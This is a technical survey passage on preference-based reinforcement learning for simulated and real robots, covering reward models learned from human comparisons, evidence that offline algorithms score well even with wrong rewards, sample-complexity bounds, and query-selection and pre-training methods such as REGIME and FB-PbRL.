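The team fitted three reward models to the same answers: the Preference Transformer, a standard model that sees only the current step, and an older kind of recurrent network that sees the history but weights all steps equally. They then used IQL to train policies on each of these rewards and on the benchmark's true reward. Each score in the table is an average over four datasets, with eight runs on each. For the mazes, walking and hopping, a score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. For the arm, the score is the success rate.

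| Tasks | True reward | Current step only | History, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 58.79 | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.37 | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 |
| Robot arm | 78.56 | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 |

The clearest gain is in the mazes. For walking and hopping, the Preference Transformer beats the standard model by 21 points, but 18 of these come from a single dataset, on which the standard model averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 30. On one arm dataset, the standard model scored higher (91.0 against 86.8). Contrastive Preference Learning, which presents a method with no reward model, later reported scores on the same human labels.

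On the walking and hopping data, the standard model scored 79.60 with synthetic labels and 62.43 with human labels, while the Preference Transformer did slightly better with human labels. The human and synthetic labels often differed. In one pair, the synthetic labeller preferred the robot nearer the goal, although that robot had flipped over and could not continue.

### A reward with a memory and a policy without one

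The Preference Transformer's reward depends on history, but the Q-function, the value function and the policy use the current state without the earlier ones. Suppose that a hopper should do a double backflip, and that it may be upright in the air in the same posture after the first rotation and after the second. The reward model can give 0 the first time and 1 the second, because its input includes the earlier steps. The Q-function assigns one value to that posture and action, so if both cases are equally common, the reward in its target averages 0.5. The policy also can't act differently after one flip than after two.

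Kim and colleagues tried to close this gap by giving the policy and the value functions the predicted reward from the previous step as an extra input. The scores fell from 49.35 to 37.79 in the mazes and from 83.72 to 76.91 for walking and hopping. They suspect that IQL's settings, which others had tuned for learning from the current state, were no longer suitable. A single number also contains little of the history that the reward model used.

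Such rewards can still be useful despite the mismatch. In a separate online experiment, run in rounds like PEBBLE's, the hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human answers, while an agent with a standard reward model failed to learn it. Speed and height at take-off are part of the current state and may largely determine how many rotations follow.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

Two studies found that offline algorithms sometimes score just as well with a reward that contains no information, so a high score from this pipeline may not show that the reward model learned what people wanted.

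Shin and colleagues replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained a policy by weighted imitation. The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Hopper, mixed replay | 1045.6 | 1127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 |
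| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 |
| Medium maze, moving ball | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

The policy extraction step partly explains this. If every reward is zero, every advantage is also zero and every weight is $e^0 = 1$, so the policy imitates the log. That is enough when the log contains competent behaviour. In the maze, the log contains a ball travelling to random places, so imitation is useless and the reward matters a great deal. In tasks that end with a fall, a positive constant reward also favours staying upright.

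The true reward was also a weak baseline. Even with it, the algorithm did half as well on the expert hopper data as on data from a partly trained hopper, so it was using the expert data poorly regardless of the reward.

The second study is larger and uses stronger algorithms. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, including IQL. They tried rewards of zero, random rewards, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several hopper and walker datasets, agents trained on these rewards did much better than imitation, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues had deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so the rewards did not penalize falling.

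Their explanation involves both the algorithm and the data. Offline algorithms are pessimistic. They assume anything outside the dataset is bad, so the agent tries to stay in situations the dataset covers for as long as possible. In the hopper data, a run ends when the robot falls, so the long runs are also the good ones. An agent that only tries to stay inside the dataset therefore learns to keep hopping. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given, subject to not leaving the dataset, so the reward hardly matters if every policy that stays inside the dataset is good.

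They suggest measuring how far a dataset helps in this way. Let $J^*$ be the best achievable return, and let $J_{\min}$ be the lowest of the returns obtained with the three wrong rewards. The estimated bias is

$$\frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\min},\, 0)}$$

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the wrong rewards still yields 80, the bias is 5. If it yields 20, the bias is 1.25, and a good score on that dataset is stronger evidence of the reward's quality.

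The objection applies more to some of Kim and colleagues' results than to others. On one walker dataset that mixes expert and partly trained behaviour, policies trained on the three learned rewards and on the true one all scored between 107 and 111, so those scores cannot be used to tell good reward models from bad. Results on the mixed replay data are harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one there, because the varied behaviour lets a policy act in many ways while staying inside the data. On the hopper's replay data, policies trained on the three learned rewards scored from 12 to 85, so the reward clearly affected the policy. Neither study of wrong rewards reports results on AntMaze, where the Preference Transformer had its largest lead. Kim and colleagues did not compare their rewards with a constant one, which would have shown whether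 the objection applies to each dataset.

Park and colleagues found that logs covering more situations generally give better policies, even if the behaviour in them is worse, because a policy often fails in states that the log does not cover. But Li and colleagues found that varied logs also make the policy depend more on the reward. Broad coverage can therefore make errors in the reward more harmful, which is a risk when the reward is fitted to a few hundred comparisons.

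A more convincing test is whether the policy can learn behaviour that the log never shows in full. Shin and colleagues took a log of a point moving between random places in an open area, and one of them compared clips from it to teach counter-clockwise orbits. The learned policy circled the area indefinitely, although no recorded run did so. Six participants in a small user study later taught the same behaviour. In another test, the log came from a cart moving at random with a pole hinged to it. On average, the pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the log and 111 under the learned policy.

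The same number of labels can give better results if the algorithm chooses the pairs well. In a small maze that needed a real reward, Shin and colleagues asked only 15 questions. Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models reached 93.5% of the performance with the true reward, against 78.2% for random pairs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose pairs by disagreement about value instead, because an uncertain reward matters little if it does not affect which behaviour is best. Suppose one value model scores two trajectories 8 and 4, and another scores them 5 and 6. The models differ by +3 on the first and −2 on the second, so the pair scores 3 − (−2) = 5. If the second model had scored them 5 and 1, both models would give the same gap between the trajectories, and the pair would score 0. To limit over-optimisation, OPRIDE also uses a smaller discount factor for records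 on which the value estimates vary most, so that uncertain future rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues report strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

### Which step and which feature

Even where the reward clearly matters, labels for whole clips give little information about what the person liked. In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) plotted learned rewards along clips of a robot arm closing a box. The standard model's rewards were almost flat and didn't mark the important steps. The Preference Transformer's rewards varied more but still differed greatly from the true reward.

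The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss shrinks as the preferred clip's lead in total reward grows, and it shrinks quickly when clips are long. Gao and colleagues argue that it vanishes once the preferred clip has the higher total, which is too strong. In a clip of 100 steps, an advantage of 0.05 per step adds up to 5, and the predicted probability is already 0.993. A model can therefore fit the labels almost perfectly with rewards that barely change from one step to the next.

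Their remedy uses one expert demonstration. For each step of a labelled clip, the algorithm finds the most similar step in the demonstration, at distance $d_t$, and sets the weight to

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(-d_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is now a temperature. With distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and a temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10. They enter the preference formula as in the Preference Transformer, but the network no longer has to work them out from the labels. The table gives success rates averaged over eight robot-arm tasks, with IQL learning from every reward.

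| Reward model | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 45.2% | 42.5% |
| Preference Transformer | 34.4% | 39.0% |
| Ranked lists of clips instead of pairs | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Weights from one demonstration | 62.1% | 68.7% |

On these tasks, the Preference Transformer did worse than the simple model it had beaten on the human-labelled benchmark. Some of the new method's lead comes from the demonstration, which gives it information the others lack. In a losing clip, a step that ruins the attempt, such as dropping the lid, looks unlike anything in the demonstration and gets a low weight, so most of the blame falls on the steps that most resemble the expert's.

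A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for storing toys. In every labelled pair, the large box is red and the small one blue. A reward model can fit all the labels by scoring red boxes higher, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one. Tien and colleagues had described the same kind of failure. The offline pipeline is especially prone to it, because if size and colour always go together in the log, more comparisons from that log cannot show which one the labels depend on.

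Hwang and colleagues therefore ask for a short reason with each answer, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the algorithm splits the vector that represents a trajectory, $\phi$, into a part that points along $\psi$ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

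If $\phi = (3, 4)$ and $\psi = (1, 0)$, then $\phi$ splits into $(3, 0)$, which lies along $\psi$, and $(0, 4)$, which is perpendicular to it. Training requires the first part to explain the preference. In one version, it also pushes the second part to contribute equally to both trajectories' rewards, so that colour cannot decide the comparison. In tests that swapped the colours, the reward models predicted preferences up to 1.5 times as accurately as the baselines. On new tasks that shared the same reasons, policies did up to twice as well.

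### How many labelled trajectories are enough

These failures raise the question of whether labels for whole trajectories can ever replace a reward for each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer it mathematically. They consider a log of $n$ trajectories with $H$ steps each, where each trajectory has one label whose average is its total reward. Their algorithm learns a policy whose return falls short of the best by at most about

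$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

The *coverage coefficient* $C$ measures how poorly the log covers the best policy's actions. If the best policy takes an action ten times as often as it appears in the log for the same state and step, $C$ is at least 10. To guarantee a shortfall below $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs about $H^4 C / \varepsilon^2$ trajectories. Doubling the number of steps $H$ therefore requires sixteen times as many trajectories for the same shortfall, or four times as many if the shortfall is a fixed share of the highest possible return.

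Learning from each trajectory's total reward instead of a reward at every step worsens the guarantee by a factor of $H$. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid this, even with two actions, good coverage and an environment that responds deterministically. Replacing each total with a comparison between two trajectories leaves the dependence on $H$ and $C$ unchanged, apart from constants that depend on the preference model. This assumes that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts and that the algorithm's set of possible reward functions includes the true one. A reward model whose only input is colour violates the second condition.

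The guarantee also requires that the goal be a sum of rewards. If a run counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$. Suppose each step has one right action and one wrong one, and each appears in the log half the time. The log then contains every right action many times, but a run of 20 steps gets all of them right only about once in a million attempts. Nearly every label records a failure without showing which step went wrong. A person comparing two failed attempts can provide more information if partial progress is visible, for instance by preferring the attempt in which the arm at least reached the handle.

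## Collecting or training before anyone is asked: two algorithms of 2023 and 2026

Ren and Xie's guarantee depends on how well the log covers the best policy's actions, and an offline algorithm cannot improve its log. An algorithm with access to an environment can collect better trajectories before the first query. PEBBLE explores for variety before labelling starts, and an algorithm from 2023 goes further by calculating which pairs of trajectories to collect. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a single round of labels on those pairs is enough to find a nearly optimal policy. FB-PbRL, from 2026, also trains policies before any labelling. It learns a family of policies from a log, then uses the comparisons to select one and adjust it.

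### Pairs that cover the features

Zhan and colleagues call their algorithm REGIME. It goes through the stages once:

1. The agent explores without rewards and learns a model of how the environment responds to its actions.
2. The algorithm uses the model to choose $N$ pairs of policies. It runs each pair in the real environment, which gives $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. People label all $N$ pairs.
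4. The algorithm fits a reward to the labels under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. It computes the policy with the highest expected reward in the learned model.

The reward must be a weighted sum of features specified in advance, such as forward speed and energy use. If $\phi(\tau)$ lists the features along trajectory $\tau$ and $\theta$ lists the unknown weights, the total reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(\tau)$. A comparison gives information only about the weights of features that differ between the two trajectories. If two runs use the same amount of energy, the answer doesn't show how much the labeller cares about energy.

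REGIME therefore looks for policies whose average features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered. Let $x$ be the difference between two policies' average features according to the model. A matrix $\Sigma$, which starts as a multiple of the identity, records the differences chosen so far. At each round the algorithm picks the pair of policies with the largest score

$$\sqrt{x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x}$$

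and then adds $x x^\top$ to $\Sigma$, which lowers the score of similar pairs. Suppose there are two features and only two pairs to choose from. The speed pair has $x = (3, 0)$, the energy pair has $x = (0, 2)$, and $\Sigma$ starts as the identity.

| Round | Diagonal of $\Sigma$ | Score of speed pair | Score of energy pair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Speed |
| 2 | 10, 1 | 0.95 | 2.00 | Energy |
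| 3 | 10, 5 | 0.95 | 0.89 | Speed |
| 4 | 19, 5 | 0.69 | 0.89 | Energy |

The rule uses the features and the environment but no reward or labels, so the same trajectories can serve many rewards. One person who wants a fast robot and another who wants an economical one can label the same pairs, and each set of labels gives its own weights and policy. Each new reward needs new labels but no new trajectories, provided it is built from the same features. If none of the features measures noise, for example, more labels will not produce a quiet robot.

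Labelling is also easier to organise, because no query depends on an earlier answer. Many people can work at once, and nobody has to wait for the robot between queries.

### How many labels are enough

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value if the number of labelled pairs is at least about

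$$N \approx \frac{\lambda\, \kappa^2 B^2 R^2 H^4 d^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $d$ is the number of features per step, and $R$ and $B$ are limits on the size of the feature and weight vectors. The starting value on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ is $\lambda$, which must be at least $4HR^2$, and $\kappa$ measures how uninformative the answers can be. Halving the permitted shortfall or doubling the number of features requires four times as many labels. Doubling the length of a run requires at least 32 times as many, because $\lambda$ also grows with $H$.

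The formula does not contain the number of states or actions. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, which uses a label for every pair it collects, needs about $(|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|\,d + \kappa^2 d^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels for $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, leaving out $B$, $R$ and $H$. With 100 states, 5 actions, 10 features and $\kappa = 10$, that is $510{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ labels. REGIME needs about as many trajectories but only $10{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

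The saving depends on having a short list of good features. Without one, the designer can give every combination of state and action its own feature, so $d = 500$ in this example. The two label counts are then 50 million and 25 million, each divided by $\varepsilon^2$.

The proof also assumes that people answer as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and that exploration produces a model of the environment that is accurate on average under any policy. Existing algorithms can learn such a model for small environments and for some larger ones with a simple structure. For one other class of environments, Zhan and colleagues avoid learning an environment model. They treat each feature in turn as the reward. A policy's average for that feature is then its value under that reward, which standard methods can estimate.

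### Lopsided pairs

The number $\kappa$ is large when some pairs are so unequal that the answer is a foregone conclusion. Suppose one trajectory's total reward is $x$ higher than the other's, and $n$ independent answers are available to estimate $x$. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better trajectory, the variance of the estimate is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)} = \frac{2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}}{n}$$

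| Difference in total reward, $x$ | Chance of choosing the better one | $2 + e^x + e^{-x}$ | Answers for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.1 | 21 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22.1 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150.4 | 602 |

When the difference is 5, nearly every answer favors the better trajectory, and a difference of 6 would produce almost the same answers, with 99.8% favoring it. Moving from 0 to 1 changes the answers much more, from 50% to 73.1%.

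The guarantee uses the worst-case $\kappa$, which is $2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$ if a trajectory's total reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$. (Zhan and colleagues print $2r_{\max}$ in the exponents, which makes the bound looser.) For $r_{\max} = 5$, $\kappa^2$ is about 22,600, compared with 16 if all trajectories were equally good. For a trajectory of 100 steps with a reward of up to 1 at each, $\kappa$ is about $e^{100}$, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

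REGIME's selection rule makes lopsided pairs more likely because it favours large differences in features. Suppose one feature has a weight of 1 and a pair differs by $c$ units of it. The information that one answer gives about the weight is $c^2/(2 + e^c + e^{-c})$, which is 0.20 for $c = 1$, 0.44 for $c = 2.4$, 0.17 for $c = 5$ and 0.005 for $c = 10$. A moderate difference is therefore the most informative. REGIME would pick the pair with $c = 10$, because it chooses pairs before there are any answers from which to estimate the weight.

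To avoid the exponential growth, Zhan and colleagues propose a second algorithm in which the labeller compares two actions in the same state by their advantage under the best policy. The largest advantage then replaces $r_{\max}$. If a wrong action never lowers the return by more than 2, $\kappa$ is at most 9.5, however long the run. But people find such comparisons hard when the actions are joint torques.

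### Asking only when the reward is uncertain

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) argues against learning the whole reward before training a policy. Without a good existing dataset, that approach has to explore every part of the environment that might matter under some reward function, which is at least as hard as ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper's method instead explores with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and asks people only when that algorithm needs a reward that is still uncertain.

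Their method sits between the learning algorithm and the labeller. It keeps as candidates all the reward functions that fit the answers so far, and it uses one fixed reference trajectory from a random policy. When the learning algorithm requests a reward for a new trajectory, the method calculates the difference between that trajectory's reward and the reference's under each candidate. If the candidates nearly agree on the difference, the method returns it without asking anyone. Otherwise people compare the two trajectories many times, and the method converts the new trajectory's share of wins into a reward. For example, 73 wins out of 100 give $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 0.99$. The method then discards the candidates that fit this reward badly.

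Wang and colleagues prove that this needs no more interaction with the environment than the underlying algorithm would need with true rewards. The number of questions depends on how complicated the reward function can be, not on how long the agent trains. However, the proof requires independent answers to the same question. One person who sees the same pair 100 times will probably repeat the first answer, so in practice the answers would have to come from different people with the same preferences.

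They also show why a labeller who never makes a mistake can be a problem. Suppose a cautious action always leads to outcome B, and a risky one leads to A or C with equal probability. The labeller prefers A to B and B to C. The right action depends on whether B is worth more than the average of A and C, which error-free comparisons cannot determine. If people make more mistakes when comparing outcomes of similar value, the frequency of their mistakes shows how far apart the values are.

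### Asking in batches

REGIME searches over all policies for the pair with the highest score. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this search is computationally intractable even in environments with few states. Their algorithm searches a short list of recorded pairs instead. It draws a random reward that is plausible given the labels so far, trains a policy on it, and records a trajectory from that policy and one from a reference policy as a pair. It repeats this with new random rewards until the unlabelled pairs contain enough new information. The algorithm then selects the most informative pairs, sends them to the labellers in one batch and refits the reward.

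The selection uses *D-optimal design*, a statistical method for planning experiments. It picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the matrix that REGIME calls $\Sigma$, because a larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. In round 3 of the example above, the determinant is $10 \times 5 = 50$. The speed pair would raise it to 95 and the energy pair to 90, so this rule also chooses speed. The two rules always choose the same pair from the same list of candidates, since adding $x$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$. The selection stops early once the chosen pairs provide as much information as labelling every recorded pair once.

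Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, using synthetic labels and ten runs. The method did about as well as PPO with the true reward. The version with D-optimal design scored highest and needed far fewer labels than the versions without it. But balancing the pole is a very simple task, and their linear reward suits it.

They also compare the theoretical label counts of the three methods. The next table shows these counts multiplied by $\varepsilon^2$, leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of a run.

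| Method | Growth in labels | $\kappa = 150$, $d = 10$ | $\kappa = 4$, $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | $\kappa^2 d^2$ | 2.25 million | 160,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | $\kappa^2 d^3$ | 22.5 million | 16 million |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | $\kappa d^3$ | 150,000 | 4 million |

The ranking depends on the problem. Random exploration adds a factor of $d$ but is computationally tractable, and a better analysis removes a factor of $\kappa$. The last row applies to a simpler version of the algorithm that queries one pair at a time.

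*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses previously collected comparisons to form a probability distribution over rewards and environments. In each episode, the algorithm draws two guesses at the reward and environment from this distribution, runs the best policy for each and asks for a comparison of the two trajectories. The existing labels reduce the number of new ones needed, and they help more when the algorithm knows how reliable the original labeller was.

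### A policy for every reward

All of these guarantees except Wang, Liu and Jin's need features to be supplied. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learn both the features and policies from a log without rewards. Their algorithm, FB-PbRL, builds on *forward-backward representations*, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021 to prepare an agent for any reward before it has seen one.

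The method separates predicting a policy's future states and actions from assigning rewards to them. Each policy has an index $z$, a vector of a few hundred numbers, and two networks learn to predict the policy's future visits. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ represents what follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $z$. The backward network $B(s',a')$ represents a possible later state and action. Their dot product $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')$ estimates how often the robot will reach $(s',a')$, with later visits discounted, relative to how often $(s',a')$ appears in the log.

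The Q-function is the sum of these visits multiplied by their rewards. Written as an average over the log $\mathcal{D}$, it is

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{(s',a')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\, r(s',a')\big] = F(s,a,z)\cdot z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[B(s',a')\,r(s',a')\big]$$

The vector $z$ therefore summarises a reward and indexes the policy that maximises it. Given a reward for each step in the log, the algorithm computes $z$ as an average and gets a policy without further training.

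Suppose $z$ has two components, which correspond roughly to time at a charging point and time in a puddle. In some state, $F$ is $(4, 1)$ for stepping left and $(2, 0)$ for stepping right. For $z = (1, -1)$ the values are 3 and 2, so the robot steps left. Someone who minds puddles more might have $z = (1, -3)$, which gives 1 and 2, so the robot steps right. (In the real algorithm $F$ also changes with $z$, because the robot's later behaviour does.)

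Training needs only recorded transitions. One loss makes the predicted visits from a state match the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there, which is the Q-learning recursion without the reward. Training samples many random values of $z$. A second loss keeps the components of $B$ uncorrelated and of equal size, so that the average of $BB^\top$ is close to the identity matrix. Pre-training takes about 20 hours for each simulated robot, and the resulting model works for all of that robot's tasks.

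### Finding $z$ from comparisons

In preference-based learning, nobody supplies the rewards that the formula for $z$ needs. Yang and colleagues first tried fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to the comparisons and putting its predictions into the formula. On two tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, running and flipping, the predictions bunched in the middle of the range whatever the true reward was, and the resulting policies scored much lower than those obtained with the true rewards.

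The plot shows a poor fit that exists before any policy exploits it, although Yang and colleagues describe this as over-optimisation. Long clips are one probable cause, because they let nearly flat rewards explain the labels. The formula for $z$ may worsen the error. If the fitted reward is $0.1r + 0.45$, the formula gives $0.1z$ plus 0.45 times the average of $B$ over the log. The constant does not affect the comparisons, but it can dominate the direction of $z$ and so select the wrong policy.

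FB-PbRL avoids the constant by fitting $z$ directly. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the components of $B$. Because the average of $BB^\top$ is close to the identity, the weights are approximately $z$ itself. If $b^+$ is the average of $B$ over the steps of the preferred clip and $b^-$ is the average over the other clip, the loss for the pair is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z\cdot b^+)}{\exp(z\cdot b^+) + \exp(z\cdot b^-)} = \log\big(1 + \exp(-z\cdot(b^+ - b^-))\big)$$

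With $b^+ = (0.6, 0.2)$ and $b^- = (0.1, 0.5)$, the loss is 0.693 at $z = (0, 0)$ and 0.371 at $z = (1, -1)$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the average over a clip instead of the sum.

While $B$ is frozen, $b^+$ and $b^-$ are fixed and the exponent is linear in $z$. The loss sums the convex function $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ of a linear expression in $z$ over many labels, so it is also convex. The search for $z$ therefore has no poor local minima, unlike the training of a reward network. It is a logistic regression with a few hundred unknowns, much like REGIME's reward fit but with learned features instead of given ones. In practice FB-PbRL also rescales $z$ to a fixed length, and since a sphere is not a convex set, the guarantee strictly covers only the search without that step.

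With $B$ frozen, $z \cdot B(s,a)$ is a reward for every step, so the method does fit a reward model with very few parameters, although Yang and colleagues emphasise that they do not train one. When they predicted the true rewards from the pre-trained $B$ by linear regression, the errors were small for all four robots, which supports the linear assumption.

### Why the search was not enough

Pre-training uses random values of $z$, spread over every direction a reward might take. The value that fits the comparisons can lie far from the vectors of the clips people preferred, in a region where $F$, $B$ and the policy are unreliable. FB-PbRL therefore continues training after the search, alternating between improving $z$ on the comparisons and retraining $F$, $B$ and the policy around the current $z$. It also uses the comparisons to adjust $B$, which moves the vectors of the preferred clips closer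 to $z$. The continued training adds about ten hours per task, and the optimization is no longer convex.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 16 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. They used logs of robots exploring for novelty, with 5 million steps per robot, to avoid logs that reward mere survival. A synthetic labeller compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips and usually declared a tie when the returns were close. The five baselines were offline methods, some with a reward model and some without, and two could choose their own queries. The table gives each robot's average score out of 1,000 over four tasks, with five runs per task.

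| Robot | Best baseline | Search for $z$ only | Pre-training plus a fitted reward model | Full FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah | 313.4 | 423.7 | 536.6 | 621.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 253.8 | 533.4 | 600.6 | 762.9 |
| Four-legged robot | 631.1 | 663.4 | 714.1 | 846.9 |
| Moving point in a maze | 337.5 | 69.1 | not reported | 570.8 |

The cheetah figure for the search alone is the mean of its four task scores (the paper gives 344.7). Further training raised the average for every robot, most in the maze, where the search alone had failed.

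The version in the fourth column also retrains the pre-trained networks, but uses an ordinary reward model. It beat the best baseline by 83 to 347 points, and replacing the reward model with the comparison loss added another 85 to 162. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the pre-trained networks and the way they produce a policy. FB-PbRL follows the Q-function directly, while the three baselines with reward models extract their policies by weighted imitation, which Park and colleagues had found weak on this kind of exploratory data.

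FB-PbRL also did well against methods that start from similar pre-training but receive true rewards for 10,000 steps. With 2,000 comparisons of clips drawn from 10,000 steps, it scored 826.3 on the four-legged robot, while the best of these methods scored 618.7. It was slightly behind on the walker (699.4 against 719.9) and well behind in the maze (501.1 against 671.1). The other methods used the rewards only to choose a policy, without retraining, so the comparison does not show that preferences are more informative than rewards.

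FB-PbRL failed on one goal in the maze, the bottom-right corner, where it scored 6.2. The agent always starts in the top left, and the log contains few visits to the bottom right. Training before anyone is asked for preferences cannot make up for places that the log barely covers.

### Few labels, wrong labels and human labels

Cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the four-legged robot's score by only about 10%. The walker's performance also declined gradually, falling slightly below that of PSM, one of the methods that use true rewards, with fewer than 500 pairs. The unlabelled log supplies most of the information about how the robot moves, so the labels only have to identify the task.

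To test the effect of noise, Yang and colleagues corrupted each label with a given probability by reversing a preference or turning it into a tie. On the four-legged robot, FB-PbRL's performance declined gradually, and it still beat every baseline when a fifth of the labels were wrong. As the error rate approached 50%, all the methods got much worse and FB-PbRL's lead shrank.

They used human labels on three robot-hand and robot-arm datasets: 100 pairs for each of two pen-turning datasets, which Kim and colleagues had released, and 200 for a button-pressing dataset. Pen-turning scores are returns, and button-pressing scores are success rates.

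| Dataset | FB-PbRL | Direct method without a reward model (DPPO) | Reward model from ranked lists (LiRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human demonstrations | 70.2 ± 9.8 | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 4.5 ± 1.8 |
| Pen, data from an imitating policy | 89.0 ± 10.1 | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 14.4 ± 8.2 |
| Button | 71.2 ± 9.5 | 50.4 ± 9.6 | 70.0 ± 8.8 |

On the pen datasets, 60% and 55% of the human answers contradicted the true reward, which is worse than chance. Yang and colleagues blame this noise for limiting their scores, but the scores are surprisingly good if most labels are wrong. The logs contain competent behaviour, and for this task the team added a component that imitates recorded actions, so much of the result may have little to do with the labels. A run with random labels would show whether that is the case.

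In the theoretical analysis of FB-PbRL, the policy's error depends on how evenly the labelled pairs cover the directions of $B$. REGIME and D-optimal design are meant to improve this coverage. Yang and colleagues drew their synthetic pairs at random, so choosing pairs for even coverage might further reduce the number of labels needed.

### Borrowed labels and imagined trajectories

Labels can also come from earlier tasks. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect 100 human comparisons on each of a few source tasks, such as closing a window, and none on the new task. A network turns each labelled pair into a vector that describes how the two clips differ. Further training makes these vectors similar across tasks while keeping the vectors of pairs with different labels apart.

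On the new task, PEBBLE trains the policy, but an algorithm replaces the labeller. It matches each new pair with source pairs by *optimal transport*, which pairs up two sets of points with the least total mismatch, here measured by comparing the distances within each set. If source pairs with 80% of the matching weight have labels favouring the first clip, the new pair gets that label with a confidence of 0.8. The algorithm lowers the confidence further if the new pair looks unlike anything in the source data.

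In simulation, PrefO2O matched or beat a version of PEBBLE that had accurate labels for the new task. With source labels from a different robot, its performance dropped by 5 to 15 percentage points. On a real arm, it stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10, compared with 2 and 1 for PEARL, an earlier method that matches raw trajectories. The transfer works because people tend to want similar things across such tasks, like a direct approach and a stable grip. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when a preference concerns something absent from the source tasks.

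*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) collects comparisons before any environment has run. Two language models, one playing the person with a goal and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of features as code, with a likely range for each. For pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. An *imagined trajectory* is a list of feature totals drawn at random from those ranges. The algorithm picks the pairs whose answer is most uncertain, requires the two trajectories to differ in at most two features so that they are easy to compare, and fits a weight to each feature.

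Tests of the method covered pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. In one insulin test, a language model labelled the pairs after reading a realistic description of the goal. The learned reward scored 0.85, against 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. On one traffic goal, the learned reward scored near zero and the directly written one scored 0.27.

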